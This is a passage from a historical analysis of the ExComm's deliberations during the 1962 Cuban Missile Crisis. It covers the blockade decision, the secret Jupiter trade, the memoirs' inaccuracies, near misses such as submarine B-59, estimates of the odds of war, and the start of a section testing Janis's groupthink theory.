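General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, disagreed with Kennedy about Berlin. He expected no reprisal if Kennedy made clear that the United States would fight for the city. He said a blockade would lead "right into war" and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Neither man could prove his forecast of what Khrushchev would do.

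General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, raised the more awkward question of why missiles in Cuba were intolerable when the Soviet Union had been able to hit the United States from its own territory for months and the Americans had not attacked it. Kennedy largely agreed that the missiles added to an existing danger without creating it. But he later suggested that Shoup was not using this as an argument against acting, and Shoup replied only that many people did. By 22 October Kennedy had chosen a course and wanted strong arguments for it. He said that day that a message from the British prime minister contained the best argument for taking no action, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962).

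The generals also disagreed about how well a strike would work. Taylor admitted at the start that "we're never sure of getting all the missiles". When Kennedy later asked LeMay how effective an air strike would be against a missile base, LeMay answered, "I think we can guarantee hitting them."

After Kennedy left, his recorder kept running. Shoup told LeMay that LeMay had "pulled the rug right out from under" Kennedy and complained at length about politicians who used force piecemeal.

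Historians differ over how the meeting affected Kennedy's thinking. History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* holds that he came to tell the Chiefs his decision, not to consult them. Naftali and Zelikow think that he left less sure of the blockade. They cite Bundy's private record that Kennedy asked him, just before leaving by helicopter, to keep the air strike open as an option until he returned. This request is hard to reconcile with the view that Kennedy had already decided.

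### The decision, 20–21 October

Kennedy returned early from his trip and heard both cases on the afternoon of 20 October. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show McNamara arguing for the blockade and Bundy handing over the plan for a strike. The CIA reported that sixteen SS-4 missiles were now operational. McNamara warned that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire the rest.

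Many of those who supported a blockade saw it as a first step. McCone wanted to give the Soviets 72 hours to dismantle the missiles, and to bomb the missiles if they did not. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, also wanted a strike after the blockade, with enough warning for Soviet personnel to leave. Rusk called an air strike "chapter two". Kennedy said that within a day or two of starting a blockade he would know whether work on the missiles had stopped, which would help him choose the next move. Waiting meant that more missiles would be ready if he then decided to attack. He accepted this, chose the blockade, and ordered that preparations for a strike continue.

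The next morning Kennedy gave Rusk and McNamara final approval for the blockade. He then heard the Air Force's case for an air strike once more from General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded it. Sweeney was certain the strike would be "successful" but admitted that it would probably not destroy all the known missiles. Taylor said that, at best, it would destroy 90 percent of them.

Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) give enough figures to work out what this meant. Officials assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30. Destroying 90 percent of 30 would leave 21 of the 48. Many of these would not have been ready to fire, but the CIA thought that 8 to 12 missiles were operational. Suppose that all of these were at known sites and that the strike had a 90 percent chance of destroying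 each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying every operational missile would then be

0.9⁸ ≈ 43 percent if there were eight

0.9¹² ≈ 28 percent if there were twelve

Even in Taylor's best case of ninety percent success, at least one working missile would more likely than not have survived, and its crew could have fired it within about four hours. The notes contain no calculation of the chance of complete success.

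The admission confirmed a choice Kennedy had already made, since Taylor and McNamara had told him much the same on the two previous days. But it ended any hope that the Air Force could guarantee complete success.

The advisers were precise about missiles and aircraft but vague about the chance of war. The minutes of 20 October, for example, describe risks as "less" or "high". Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, quoted by Dickinson College, reports that Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at one in three, while Bundy put them at one in 100, although the two had attended many of the same meetings. In 1961, the phrase "fair chance" had hidden the same kind of disagreement.

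### Gibson on suppression

On 16 October, McNamara said that any strike must come before the missiles were operational. Given that premise, the blockade was a strange choice, because it gave the Soviets time to get more missiles ready, and many of its supporters planned to bomb the missiles if it failed. For anyone who accepted the premise, the blockade would lead either to a negotiated settlement or to a strike on operational missiles, which McNamara had warned against.

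The sociologist David Gibson argues in *Avoiding catastrophe* (2011) that Kennedy's choice depended on what he calls suppression, in which members kept one another from discussing a particular danger, in this case a later attack on operational missiles. Members can suppress a danger without planning to, by leaving it out, censoring themselves, mentioning it too vaguely for anyone to respond, not taking it up when somebody else mentions it, or cutting off the story before it reaches the frightening part.

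In a *Book review* (2013) of Gibson's later *Talk at the Brink*, Steyer and Laroche describe how he cut the twenty-odd hours of tape to five, keeping only the talk about three decisions, and transcribed it again in fine detail. He used conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies how people take turns, interrupt and respond. He treated each option as a story about the future and traced which consequences the speakers included in it. Nobody has witnessed the future, so such a story has to persuade by making each step plausibly follow from the last. Speakers can therefore change how it ends by what they add or omit.

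According to the transcript of 19 October, Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, told Kennedy that a blockade would not affect the weapons already in Cuba and would give the Soviets time to assemble their missiles and aircraft. He said the conflict would escalate and the United States would have to use force later on worse terms, probably with far greater casualties at home if the other side fired.

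Kennedy answered only the last part of Anderson's scenario. He recalled that the Soviets had expelled two Americans after the Americans expelled two Soviet officials. "Tit for tat," Anderson agreed. Kennedy said the Soviets could not let him destroy their missiles and kill many Russians without responding, most likely in Berlin. LeMay and Taylor then argued with him about Berlin. Nobody returned to the part of Anderson's scenario in which the missiles in Cuba were ready and the Americans had to bomb them.

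The next day, McNamara said that a blockade would take a long time and cause political trouble at home, and that it might make the United States look weaker. His list of disadvantages left out the same danger, that more missiles would become operational, although he had stressed it on 16 October. When Taylor insisted that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, Rusk replied that a blockade would keep out additional ones. Ball said that there might be no warheads in Cuba, and Sorensen said that the build-up would end. None of them explained what would happen if the crews finished preparing the missiles already in Cuba and Kennedy then decided to attack.

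But the political scientist Frank Harvey objects that Gibson's evidence does not overturn the standard accounts of the crisis, and the same minutes partly support him. They show that participants raised the danger of a launch several times in the meeting at which Kennedy decided. As soon as McNamara finished his list, Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade. Rusk asked Taylor whether they dared to attack operational sites, and Taylor answered that the risk was smaller than that of leaving the missiles in place. Dillon said that a blockade followed by force would involve "the great danger" of a launch.

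The tapes also omit the State Department sessions of 17 and 19 October and the meeting of 20 October, so historians depend on notes and minutes for much of the period in which opinion shifted. Gibson most needs recordings from this period, because minutes can show that a speaker mentioned a danger but rarely show how the others reacted.

Kim and Martín offer a rival explanation. They traced the views of Kennedy, McNamara, Rusk, Bundy and Taylor from 16 to 20 October, and concluded that policy choices depended heavily on whether the Soviets could feasibly retaliate with nuclear weapons. On this account, people turned away from a strike as more missiles became operational because they took the danger of nuclear retaliation seriously. Bundy doesn't fit the theory well, because he moved towards a strike on 19 October, just as analysts were declaring the first sites operational.

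Gibson's evidence explains the advisers' agreement better than it explains Kennedy's decision. Kennedy knew that a blockade would make a later strike more dangerous, and he may have accepted this because the other options seemed worse. His advisers disagreed about what should follow a failed blockade, but they could support the same first step because they seldom pursued that question.

### Decision by objection

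In 1983, when most of the tapes were still secret, the organisation theorist Paul Anderson had given a different account of how the group worked, based on the detailed notes of four ExComm meetings. According to Steyer and Laroche, he concluded that the members made a series of yes-or-no choices, considering one course of action at a time. Textbook models of rational choice assume instead that people list all their options and compare them. Anderson called the ExComm's process "decision-making by objection".

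The first week fits this description fairly well. The group first considered an air strike, and some members objected that it would resemble Pearl Harbor and would miss some missiles. When the group turned to a blockade, the objection was that it would leave the existing missiles in place, and its supporters answered by keeping a strike in reserve. The Pearl Harbor objection also introduced the aim of not looking like the aggressor, which had hardly come up in the first discussion.

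A group that decides in this way may choose the first course whose faults it can tolerate, even if a better one would have come up later. A bad option can also survive if members hold back the main objection to it. The working groups of 19 October partly remedied these problems by leading to a meeting at which Kennedy could directly compare the risks of two written plans.

### Had Kennedy already decided?

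Cohn questions whether the debate mattered much to the decision. In her chapter in Nathan's collection, she argues that Kennedy chose the blockade early and used the ExComm to build support for it. The Navy had started moving ships into position for a possible blockade on 3 October, almost two weeks before the group first met. By Sorensen's account, Kennedy had come to favor a blockade by 18 October. On the 19th, he told his aide Kenneth O'Donnell that he would make his own decision if he couldn't get a consensus.

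Kennedy cared about the appearance of agreement. On 21 October each adviser brought a written recommendation, as Robert Kennedy had asked, but the President refused to collect them. Cohn suggests that the President may not have wanted a record of opposition. The next day he told the group to treat the blockade as a consensus they had all helped to reach, and to "sing one song" in public.

The early part of Cohn's argument is weaker. The armed forces had prepared for an air strike and an invasion as well as a blockade, so their preparations do not show which option Kennedy preferred. Cohn also says that the earlier plans treated a blockade only as an addition to an air strike or invasion. On 16 October, Kennedy said he would at least bomb the missiles.

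She also overstates how long the advisers went on arguing after President Kennedy had decided. She counts at least three days from a request to Robert Kennedy and Sorensen, which she dates to 18 October in one passage and 19 October in another. Naftali and Zelikow date it to the 19th, little more than a day before the meeting of 20 October. On the same morning as the request, President Kennedy asked Bundy to keep the air strike option open.

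Kennedy probably changed his mind between 16 and 18 October, while his advisers were raising their main objections to a strike, and then leaned towards a blockade without being certain of it. From the 19th on, he was both testing his choice and recruiting support for it, two aims that can conflict.

### Stevenson's proposal

Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, went further than anyone else in arguing for negotiation. At the meeting of 20 October he opposed a surprise strike, which he thought would end in an invasion, and supported the blockade. He also urged Kennedy to offer Khrushchev a settlement in which the United States would withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and give up Guantánamo, its naval base in Cuba, in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles.

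Kennedy "sharply rejected" giving up Guantánamo, according to the JFK Library's minutes, because it would suggest that the United States had been frightened into retreat. He was willing to discuss the missiles in Turkey, but only later. Stevenson's idea was less extreme than this reaction suggests. Earlier in the same meeting, McNamara had said the United States would have to be prepared to withdraw its missiles from Turkey and Italy, and perhaps to accept a time limit on its use of Guantánamo. McNamara presented these as concessions to make after negotiations began, whereas Stevenson wanted to offer a deal from the start.

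Robert Kennedy told his brother afterwards that Stevenson wasn't strong or tough enough to represent the country at the United Nations during the crisis. In Cohn's account, the President defended Stevenson, saying he had risked being called an appeaser to make an argument that "needed to be stated" and that nobody else had the guts to make.

In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published harsher criticism of Adlai Stevenson. An article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the President, quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich". By then Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, but most of the people who had attended the meeting with Stevenson did not know it.

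## The ExComm on 27 October 1962

By Saturday 27 October the blockade had been in force for several days, but Soviet crews in Cuba were still working on the missile sites day and night. Kennedy doubted that a blockade alone would remove the missiles, and on Friday he had told the ExComm that he would get them out only by invading Cuba or by trading something for them.

McGeorge Bundy transcribed the tapes of Saturday's meetings in the 1980s, and *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight, 1987) is a shortened version of his transcript. Bundy had argued against Kennedy on the main question of the day, so he was not a neutral transcriber. The historian Sheldon Stern warns in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* (History News Network) that even a word-for-word transcript depends partly on the transcriber's judgement.

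### Two letters from Khrushchev

A long private letter from Khrushchev had reached the White House on Friday. He proposed that the United States declare that it would not invade Cuba or support an invasion, and said that Soviet military specialists would then no longer need to be there. McNamara reread the letter on Saturday and complained that it was twelve pages of "fluff" that never offered to remove the missiles. But Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official, had put the bargain more plainly to the American television reporter John Scali, saying that the Soviets would withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade.

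On Saturday morning Moscow broadcast another letter, adding a demand that the United States remove its "analogous weapons" from Turkey. These were fifteen Jupiters, early nuclear missiles that Turkey owned, with warheads in American custody. Rusk recalled hearing that a tourist with a small rifle could have shot holes in them from a public road.

*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) quotes a letter in which Rusk says Kennedy asked him in 1961 to discuss withdrawing the Jupiters with the Turks. The Turkish foreign minister objected that his parliament had only just approved Turkey's share of the cost. He also wanted to keep the missiles until American submarines carrying Polaris missiles could replace them, in the spring of 1963 at the earliest. Kennedy accepted a delay. The Jupiters were therefore still in place in October 1962, and he had to decide whether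 to give them up under threat.

### Kennedy's case for the trade

Kennedy learned of the public letter from a news report during a meeting. His advisers at first thought the report might be wrong, then looked for reasons to ignore the new demand and answer Friday's letter. Kennedy told them the Soviet offer would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational person. He repeated this point in various ways all day.

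His advisers worried mainly about NATO, the American-led military alliance to which Turkey belonged. Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze reported that the American ambassador in Turkey considered a withdrawal "absolutely anathema" to the Turks. Bundy said the allies would conclude that the United States was selling them out for its own interests. He called this view irrational and crazy, but also "a terribly powerful fact". Dillon feared that the Soviets would then demand the removal of other American bases. Sorensen said that practically everyone in the room preferred the terms of the private letter.

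Kennedy replied that the allies did not understand the alternative. They thought refusing the trade meant continuing the blockade, when it might mean an attack on Cuba within two or three days. The Soviets might then seize Berlin or strike Turkey. He reminded his advisers "how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow" and said the same allies would then say he should have accepted the trade.

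Giving up the Jupiter missiles would certainly have done some harm, but the fair comparison was with the probable results of refusing, including the chance of war. The advisers described the damage to NATO in detail but seldom compared it with the damage a war would do to the alliance's members.

The ExComm focused on a trade or an attack, although it had other options. In the afternoon Bundy pointed out that nobody had thought for some hours about enlarging the blockade, for example by stopping oil. The group also felt strong pressure to finish quickly, which Welch and Blight find hard to explain. The larger SS-5 missiles would not be ready until December, and the smaller SS-4s might already have been usable, so a few more days of blockade would not obviously have made the military danger much worse. Possible explanations for the pressure include the growing risk to American reconnaissance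 planes and the worry that world opinion would turn against a government that had refused a reasonable offer.

### Thompson's disagreement with the President

Several advisers suggested accepting the bargain in the private letter and leaving Turkey out of the reply. Kennedy didn't think this would work, since Khrushchev had now publicly asked for more. In the afternoon he said that the United States would have to take its weapons out of Turkey.

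Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador to Moscow, said, "I don't agree, Mr. President." He thought Khrushchev needed above all to be able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion. The private letter showed that Khrushchev had been willing to settle for this only the night before, and the new demand might be an attempt to see whether the Americans would concede more.

Kennedy remained doubtful but agreed to try. His reply accepted the bargain roughly as Fomin had described it and did not mention the Jupiters. The tactic became known as the "Trollope ploy", after the heroines in Anthony Trollope's novels who eagerly treat an ambiguous gesture as a marriage proposal.

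Welch and Blight consider Thompson the only member of the ExComm who judged the Soviet position accurately, and the only one present with extensive knowledge of the Soviets. But Stern, in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, calls Thompson's advice "erratic, inconsistent, and contradictory". Thompson does sound less cautious later in the transcript. He suggested that the Soviets would change their minds if the Americans stopped a ship or destroyed an anti-aircraft missile site, though destroying the site would have killed Russians.

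That evening Kennedy privately added a promise about the Jupiters to the offer, so Khrushchev's acceptance the next day doesn't show whether he would have settled for the no-invasion pledge alone, as Thompson had forecast. Even if Thompson was wrong, he improved the discussion by contradicting the President on a point he knew more about than anyone else present and giving a specific reason. His argument persuaded Kennedy to try the smaller offer before making a larger concession in public.

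### The two U-2s

On 27 October, the ExComm learned that a U-2 spy plane had strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia, and the advisers briefly discussed what to say about it in public. Late in the afternoon, they heard that an anti-aircraft missile had shot down another U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

Shortly before this news, General Taylor had reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted to begin a large air strike by Monday morning, followed by an invasion, unless there was clear evidence that the Soviets were dismantling the missiles. Robert Kennedy said, "That was a surprise," and people laughed. The mood changed when they heard about Anderson. The President called the shootdown an escalation, and McNamara proposed destroying the responsible missile site at dawn.

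Kennedy at first seemed willing to order the reprisal without announcing it. By the evening he had decided to wait. If the Soviets or Cubans fired on American planes again on Sunday and he had received no satisfactory answer, he would consider attacking all the anti-aircraft missile sites on Monday.

The ExComm spent only a small part of the day's discussion on the loss of the plane. Kennedy soon returned to Turkey and NATO, which suggests he was still thinking mainly about a settlement.

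### The discussion without Kennedy

While Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara laid out what would happen if the offer failed. He asked the others to hear him through before attacking any of his steps:

1. Surveillance flights would continue to come under fire, so the United States would soon have to attack Cuba.
2. It would have to be an all-out attack, which would almost certainly lead to an invasion.
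3. If the Jupiters were still in Turkey, the Soviets would probably attack them.
4. NATO would have to respond, at the very least by attacking Soviet warships or naval bases in the Black Sea with conventional weapons.

McNamara called the result "damned dangerous". He wanted to disarm the Jupiters before attacking Cuba, so that the Soviets would have less reason to hit Turkey. Vice President Johnson asked why, if McNamara was willing to give up the missiles anyway, the United States should not trade them and avoid the invasion.

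Opposition to a trade now weakened. George Ball, who had warned in the morning that merely talking to the Turks would undermine the American position, said he would far rather trade the missiles. Bundy asked what would be left of NATO. Ball answered that the alliance would survive, and that if it could not, it was not much use. McCone wanted to trade the Jupiters "right now" and threaten to destroy the anti-aircraft sites if anyone fired on another American plane.

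Gibson's idea of suppression helps explain this change. This time McNamara traced the consequences of an attack on Cuba through to fighting between NATO and the Soviet Union, and two of his listeners quickly became more willing to make concessions for a settlement.

Kennedy seems to have missed most of this. When he came back, Ball, McCone and McNamara were apparently elsewhere drafting messages. Bundy told him that opinions differed substantially and asked Thompson to explain. Thompson argued against giving any sign that the United States would accept a trade. The President heard a clear case against his own view from the one man who had already persuaded him to change his mind that day, but he did not hear that some earlier opponents now agreed with him. He still did not give up the idea of a trade, saying that if he invaded Cuba after turning down a deal on the missiles, "I don't see how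 we'll have a very good war."

### Kennedy's private channels

President Kennedy then settled the next step with a smaller group. At about 7.45 that evening, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba. By his own account, he also said that the United States needed a commitment by the next day to remove the missile bases, and would otherwise remove them itself. He said that there could be no public bargain over the Jupiters, but that they would be gone soon after the crisis.

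This was the Jupiter trade, although the Americans avoided calling it a trade. According to Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, the deal required secrecy and stayed secret for about 25 years. Only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of it. Johnson did not, even after he became President. Welch and Blight add that Taylor and Nitze never learned that Robert Kennedy had gone to see Dobrynin that evening.

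The full ExComm met again at nine. Robert Kennedy came in from visiting Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, whom he had just told that the American missiles in Turkey would be removed. Blight thinks that only a few members knew about the visit, probably Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, Sorensen and Thompson. Robert Kennedy argued that the Americans should not mention Turkey to their NATO allies the next day, because the Soviets would push for more if they discovered that the United States was willing to deal.

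The President may also have prepared another way to end the crisis. In a letter of February 1987, Rusk revealed that Kennedy had told him to telephone Andrew Cordier, then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement for U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, proposing that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey and the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Cordier was to pass it to U Thant only after a further signal. Kennedy could then have accepted a public trade as a United Nations proposal, without appearing to give in to a Soviet demand. Khrushchev's acceptance on Sunday made the signal unnecessary.

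As far as Rusk knew, only he, Kennedy and Cordier were aware of the plan. The evidence for it rests on Rusk's memory almost 25 years later, and other members' memories of the same week have proved poor. The instruction fits what Kennedy said on the tapes, but even if he had the statement prepared, he may not have decided to use it.

Kennedy could bypass his advisers because the ExComm had no power to decide; a majority vote that afternoon would probably have gone against the trade. His judgement of the Jupiters seems better than that of most of the committee, but keeping the private promise from some members had drawbacks. They could not point out any faults in it, and they continued to plan for Sunday and Monday without knowing the most important term of the American offer. Bernstein wonders whether Johnson would have negotiated more readily over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had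 ended the crisis with a concession. Nobody can test this, but Johnson certainly took office with a false account of what toughness had achieved.

### What the memoirs got wrong

Kennedy's aides helped create the false example. Sorensen and Schlesinger published books in the mid-1960s that presented the crisis as a triumph of firmness and skill. Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* followed in 1969, with a misleading account of the reply to Khrushchev. He wrote that he had suggested ignoring the public letter and answering the private one. On the tape, Bundy suggested answering the private letter just after news of the public one came in, and others developed the idea. The story also hid the promise about Turkey. Stern, the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes, calls the ploy a myth meant to conceal the compromise.

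Several of his other corrections for History News Network concern the ExComm's reliability as a group:

| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | What Stern found |
|---|---|
| Some members seemed to lose their judgement and stability under pressure | Nothing on the tapes supports this |
| Rusk often could not attend | Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings |
| The President had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey some time before | He had discussed it but never gave the order, and the Americans were due to hand one site to Turkish control that month |
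| Robert Kennedy supported the blockade and resisted military action | He continued to press for an invasion, and in the second week revived the idea of bombing the missiles |

Stern also shows that Schlesinger's 1978 biography quotes Robert Kennedy accurately but out of context. On 16 October, he warned that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people" while arguing that bombing was inadequate and that the United States should invade. The biography uses the warning as evidence that he was a dove from the start.

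Politics may have shaped the book from the beginning. Kenneth O'Donnell, the President's aide, reportedly read a draft about six months after the assassination and said, "I thought your brother was president during the missile crisis." Robert Kennedy, who ran for the Senate that year, is supposed to have replied, "He's not running, and I am." The anecdote comes from a conversation in 2011, and another version gives a different reply.

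Stern goes too far when he calls the account of the meetings in *Thirteen Days* "largely fictional", because a tape supports the memoir on at least one revealing point. The book describes the brothers agreeing that the President would have faced impeachment if he had not acted against the missiles, and the tape contains almost the same exchange.

Other participants remembered a more dramatic day than the tapes record. Sorensen called the Saturday night meeting "rancorous", and Ball recalled the supporters of an air strike becoming more ferocious. But Bundy, who listened to the recordings repeatedly, heard nobody raise his voice in anger. Dillon, McCone, Nitze and Taylor spoke relatively little. Welch and Blight suggest that some of these men either did not tell the President everything they thought or later misremembered their own opinions. Even allowing for arguments away from the microphones,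 a reader who relied on the memoirs would misjudge how heated the discussion was and who favoured what.

### What the ExComm did not know

The advisers also relied on false or incomplete information about Cuba. According to Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025), the Soviets had 40,000 men on the island, while the CIA assumed there were no more than a couple of thousand. Other counts put the Soviet force nearer 43,000. The Soviets also had roughly a hundred tactical nuclear weapons there, designed for use on a battlefield, and the Americans knew almost nothing about them. American intelligence never confirmed whether the longer-range missiles had warheads, although the Soviets had stored the warheads nearby.

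The tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba made an invasion more dangerous than the ExComm knew. The plan called for days of bombing, followed by a landing of more than 90,000 troops. The bombers would have been unlikely to destroy weapons whose existence and location the Americans did not know, and Glaeser has little doubt that Soviet units would have fired them at the landing force. McNamara said thirty years later that American forces attacked with nuclear weapons would certainly have responded with their own. On 27 October he had described a wider war beginning with a Soviet attack on Turkey, but a nuclear war could have started in Cuba before then.

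The ExComm also did not know why a missile crew had shot down Anderson's plane. Deputy Under Secretary of State Alexis Johnson reasoned that undisciplined Cubans might fire an anti-aircraft gun, but that a Russian crew firing a missile was "not any accident". The crew did fire deliberately, but Moscow had not ordered it. The Soviet commander in Cuba had told his officers not to fire without his explicit confirmation. He was ill and his deputies could not reach him, so they gave the order themselves.

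Glaeser, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, uses cases like this to explain how military routines drove the crisis. In peacetime, soldiers mostly follow settled procedures and the official chain of command. Once they are in the field and expect an attack, they rely more on their training, nearby officers and what the enemy seems to be doing. The Soviet air-defence crews in Cuba had spent a sleepless night expecting an invasion. They had learned that bombers usually follow reconnaissance planes, and they were trained to shoot in that situation.

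The U-2 over Siberia was there because of another routine, a flight scheduled before the crisis to collect air samples near the North Pole for evidence of Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles then took off to protect it. To the Soviets, the plane could have looked like reconnaissance before a bombing raid. "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. Glaeser argues that a harmless standing arrangement had become dangerous because circumstances had changed, without anyone having to disobey or misunderstand an order.

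Kennedy and Khrushchev each made matters worse by assuming that the other controlled his own forces. Each could therefore read a local officer's decision as a message from the opposing leader. McNamara did not know what some of his own commanders were doing. He learned only at a conference in 1987 that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers and missiles, had announced in plain language instead of code that they were moving to the highest alert short of war.

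Bernstein criticises the ExComm for hardly considering such errors. He also says that no member suggested that Khrushchev might have sent the missiles partly to defend Cuba. Both criticisms are fair to most of the group, but Thompson and Johnson were partial exceptions. Thompson saw that Khrushchev would want to claim that he had stopped an invasion. Johnson objected to dropping flares over the missile sites during night flights, because "some crazy Russian captain" might "just pull a trigger". He said this while the President was out of the room, and nobody pursued it.

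### The dispute over submarine B-59

The best-known near miss took place at sea that evening. American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the Navy did not know the submarine had a nuclear torpedo. The Americans had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but it very probably never reached the submarine commanders. B-59's crew had been underwater for days, the batteries were almost empty, and men were fainting in the heat.

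The disagreement is about how close the captain, Valentin Savitsky, came to using the torpedo. A dramatic version became famous at a 2002 conference in Havana. According to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, documents released there indicated that only a third officer's intervention had prevented an attack. Thomas Blanton told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Vasily Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine group and happened to be travelling on B-59.

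Arkhipov described the incident at a meeting in Moscow in 1997. The National Security Archive, which later published his talk, says it "implicitly confirms" that the captain could have used the torpedo. This is much weaker than saying that Arkhipov stopped a launch. History News Network's *Newly Translated Documents Give Fuller Picture of Nuclear Danger* says aggressive American tactics blinded and disoriented the captain, who panicked and came close to firing.

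Glaeser places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. According to men on board, an American plane opened fire with machine guns. Savitsky ordered an emergency dive and told the crew to get the nuclear torpedo ready, but Arkhipov persuaded him to stop. In this account, the depth charges had exhausted and alarmed the crew, but Savitsky gave the order in response to the plane.

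There is fairly good evidence that Savitsky had a nuclear weapon, could not consult Moscow while submerged, and had reason to think he was under attack. Whether he would have fired is uncertain, because the evidence is a handful of recollections that became public decades later. His ability to fire still matters for judging the ExComm, whose members were debating how to respond to Khrushchev while a submarine captain they could not contact was physically able to start a nuclear exchange.

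### How likely was war?

Kennedy told Sorensen afterwards that the odds of the Soviets going to war had seemed to him "between one out of three and even". Bundy's estimate of one in 100 was for nuclear war, so the two men may have been estimating different things. A conventional battle over Berlin, for example, would count as war in Kennedy's estimate but not in Bundy's.

Even if both meant nuclear war, the peaceful outcome tells us little about who was right. Peace had a 99 percent chance if Bundy was right and a 67 percent chance if the true risk was one in three. The outcome therefore favours Bundy's estimate by a ratio of only

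0.99 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5

Someone who had thought Bundy's estimate of one in 100 and the estimate of one in three equally plausible on 27 October should have been about 60 percent confident in Bundy's after the crisis ended peacefully. If the higher estimate is even odds instead of one in three, a peaceful end is about twice as likely under Bundy's estimate, and confidence in his should be about 66 percent. Eight similar crises would all have to end peacefully for the evidence to favour one in 100 over one in three by at least 20 to 1.

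The near misses show how the crisis could have gone wrong and are the main evidence that luck mattered. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* calls the peaceful end "history's luckiest nonevent". Besides the U-2s and B-59, Bernstein mentions a test launch of an intercontinental missile from California, which Soviet agents might have mistaken for the start of an attack. Glaeser adds that an American missile crew on Okinawa appears to have received a launch order, which a sceptical local commander questioned until his superiors withdrew it. McNamara came to believe that leaders cannot manage such crises and must avoid them.

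The counterargument is that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid war and became more so as it came closer. Katzenstein (2025) writes in *The Missiles of 1962* that they stopped fighting each other and united against the threat of a nuclear war that both dreaded. The economist Thomas Schelling held that nuclear wars result from decisions, not accidents. When the film director Stanley Kubrick asked him soon after the crisis how such a war might plausibly begin, Schelling could not think of a way.

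Welch and Blight put the chance that the Americans would have started a war at "next to zero", because Kennedy was prepared to trade the Jupiter missiles first. Glaeser thinks Kennedy would more likely than not have invaded Cuba if Khrushchev had refused to back down, since American voters would have punished him for accepting the Soviet missiles there. But on 27 October Kennedy discussed at length how a trade would affect NATO and never mentioned the elections ten days away. Because his promise to remove the Jupiters was secret, he could also make that concession without political damage at home.

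The leaders' caution reduced one part of the risk. An accident usually had to provoke a deliberate response before it could become a war, and a leader could withhold that response, as Kennedy did when he refused to retaliate at once for Anderson's death. Caution in Washington and Moscow had much less effect on a submarine captain or an artillery officer who already had a nuclear weapon and believed that the war had begun. On B-59, and apparently on Okinawa, the restraint came from men at the scene.

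Kennedy was also preparing for possible military action. On Saturday night he agreed to call up 24 air reserve squadrons, which an invasion would need, and he was considering a Monday attack on all the anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba, which had Soviet crews. Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington at nine on Sunday morning, before Kennedy had to decide whether to attack.

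## Tests of the groupthink theory

Irving Janis knew how all his cases had ended before he analysed them. For his 1972 book he chose four American decisions that had turned out badly: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam. He compared them with two that had turned out well, the Marshall Plan of aid to post-war Europe and the missile crisis, and used the contrast to identify the symptoms of groupthink. Anyone who searches the records of a known disaster for bad judgement is likely to find some. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) cites evidence that people who learn that a group failed infer that it also made its decisions badly.

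### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Studying mainly failures creates a separate problem. If advisers censored themselves in 80 percent of all presidential decisions, good and bad, an investigator who examined five disasters would find self-censorship in about four of them, even if it did nothing to cause them. To learn whether a condition matters, the investigator has to know how much more common it is in bad decisions than in good ones.

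In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley compared Janis's cases, using Janis's own descriptions, and split the missile crisis into two decisions. In his view the group first agreed, quickly and through groupthink, that the missiles called for a tough military response, and then chose the blockade with care. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists how many of eight supposed causes of groupthink McCauley found in each case.

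| Decision | McCauley's verdict | Causes present, out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor | Groupthink | 3 |
| Advance into North Korea | Groupthink | 5 |
| Bay of Pigs | Groupthink | 5 |
| Escalation in Vietnam | Groupthink | 6 |
| Watergate cover-up | Groupthink | 8 |
| Missile crisis: need for a military response | Groupthink | 6 |
| Missile crisis: choice of the blockade | Careful | 5 |
| Marshall Plan | Careful | 4 |

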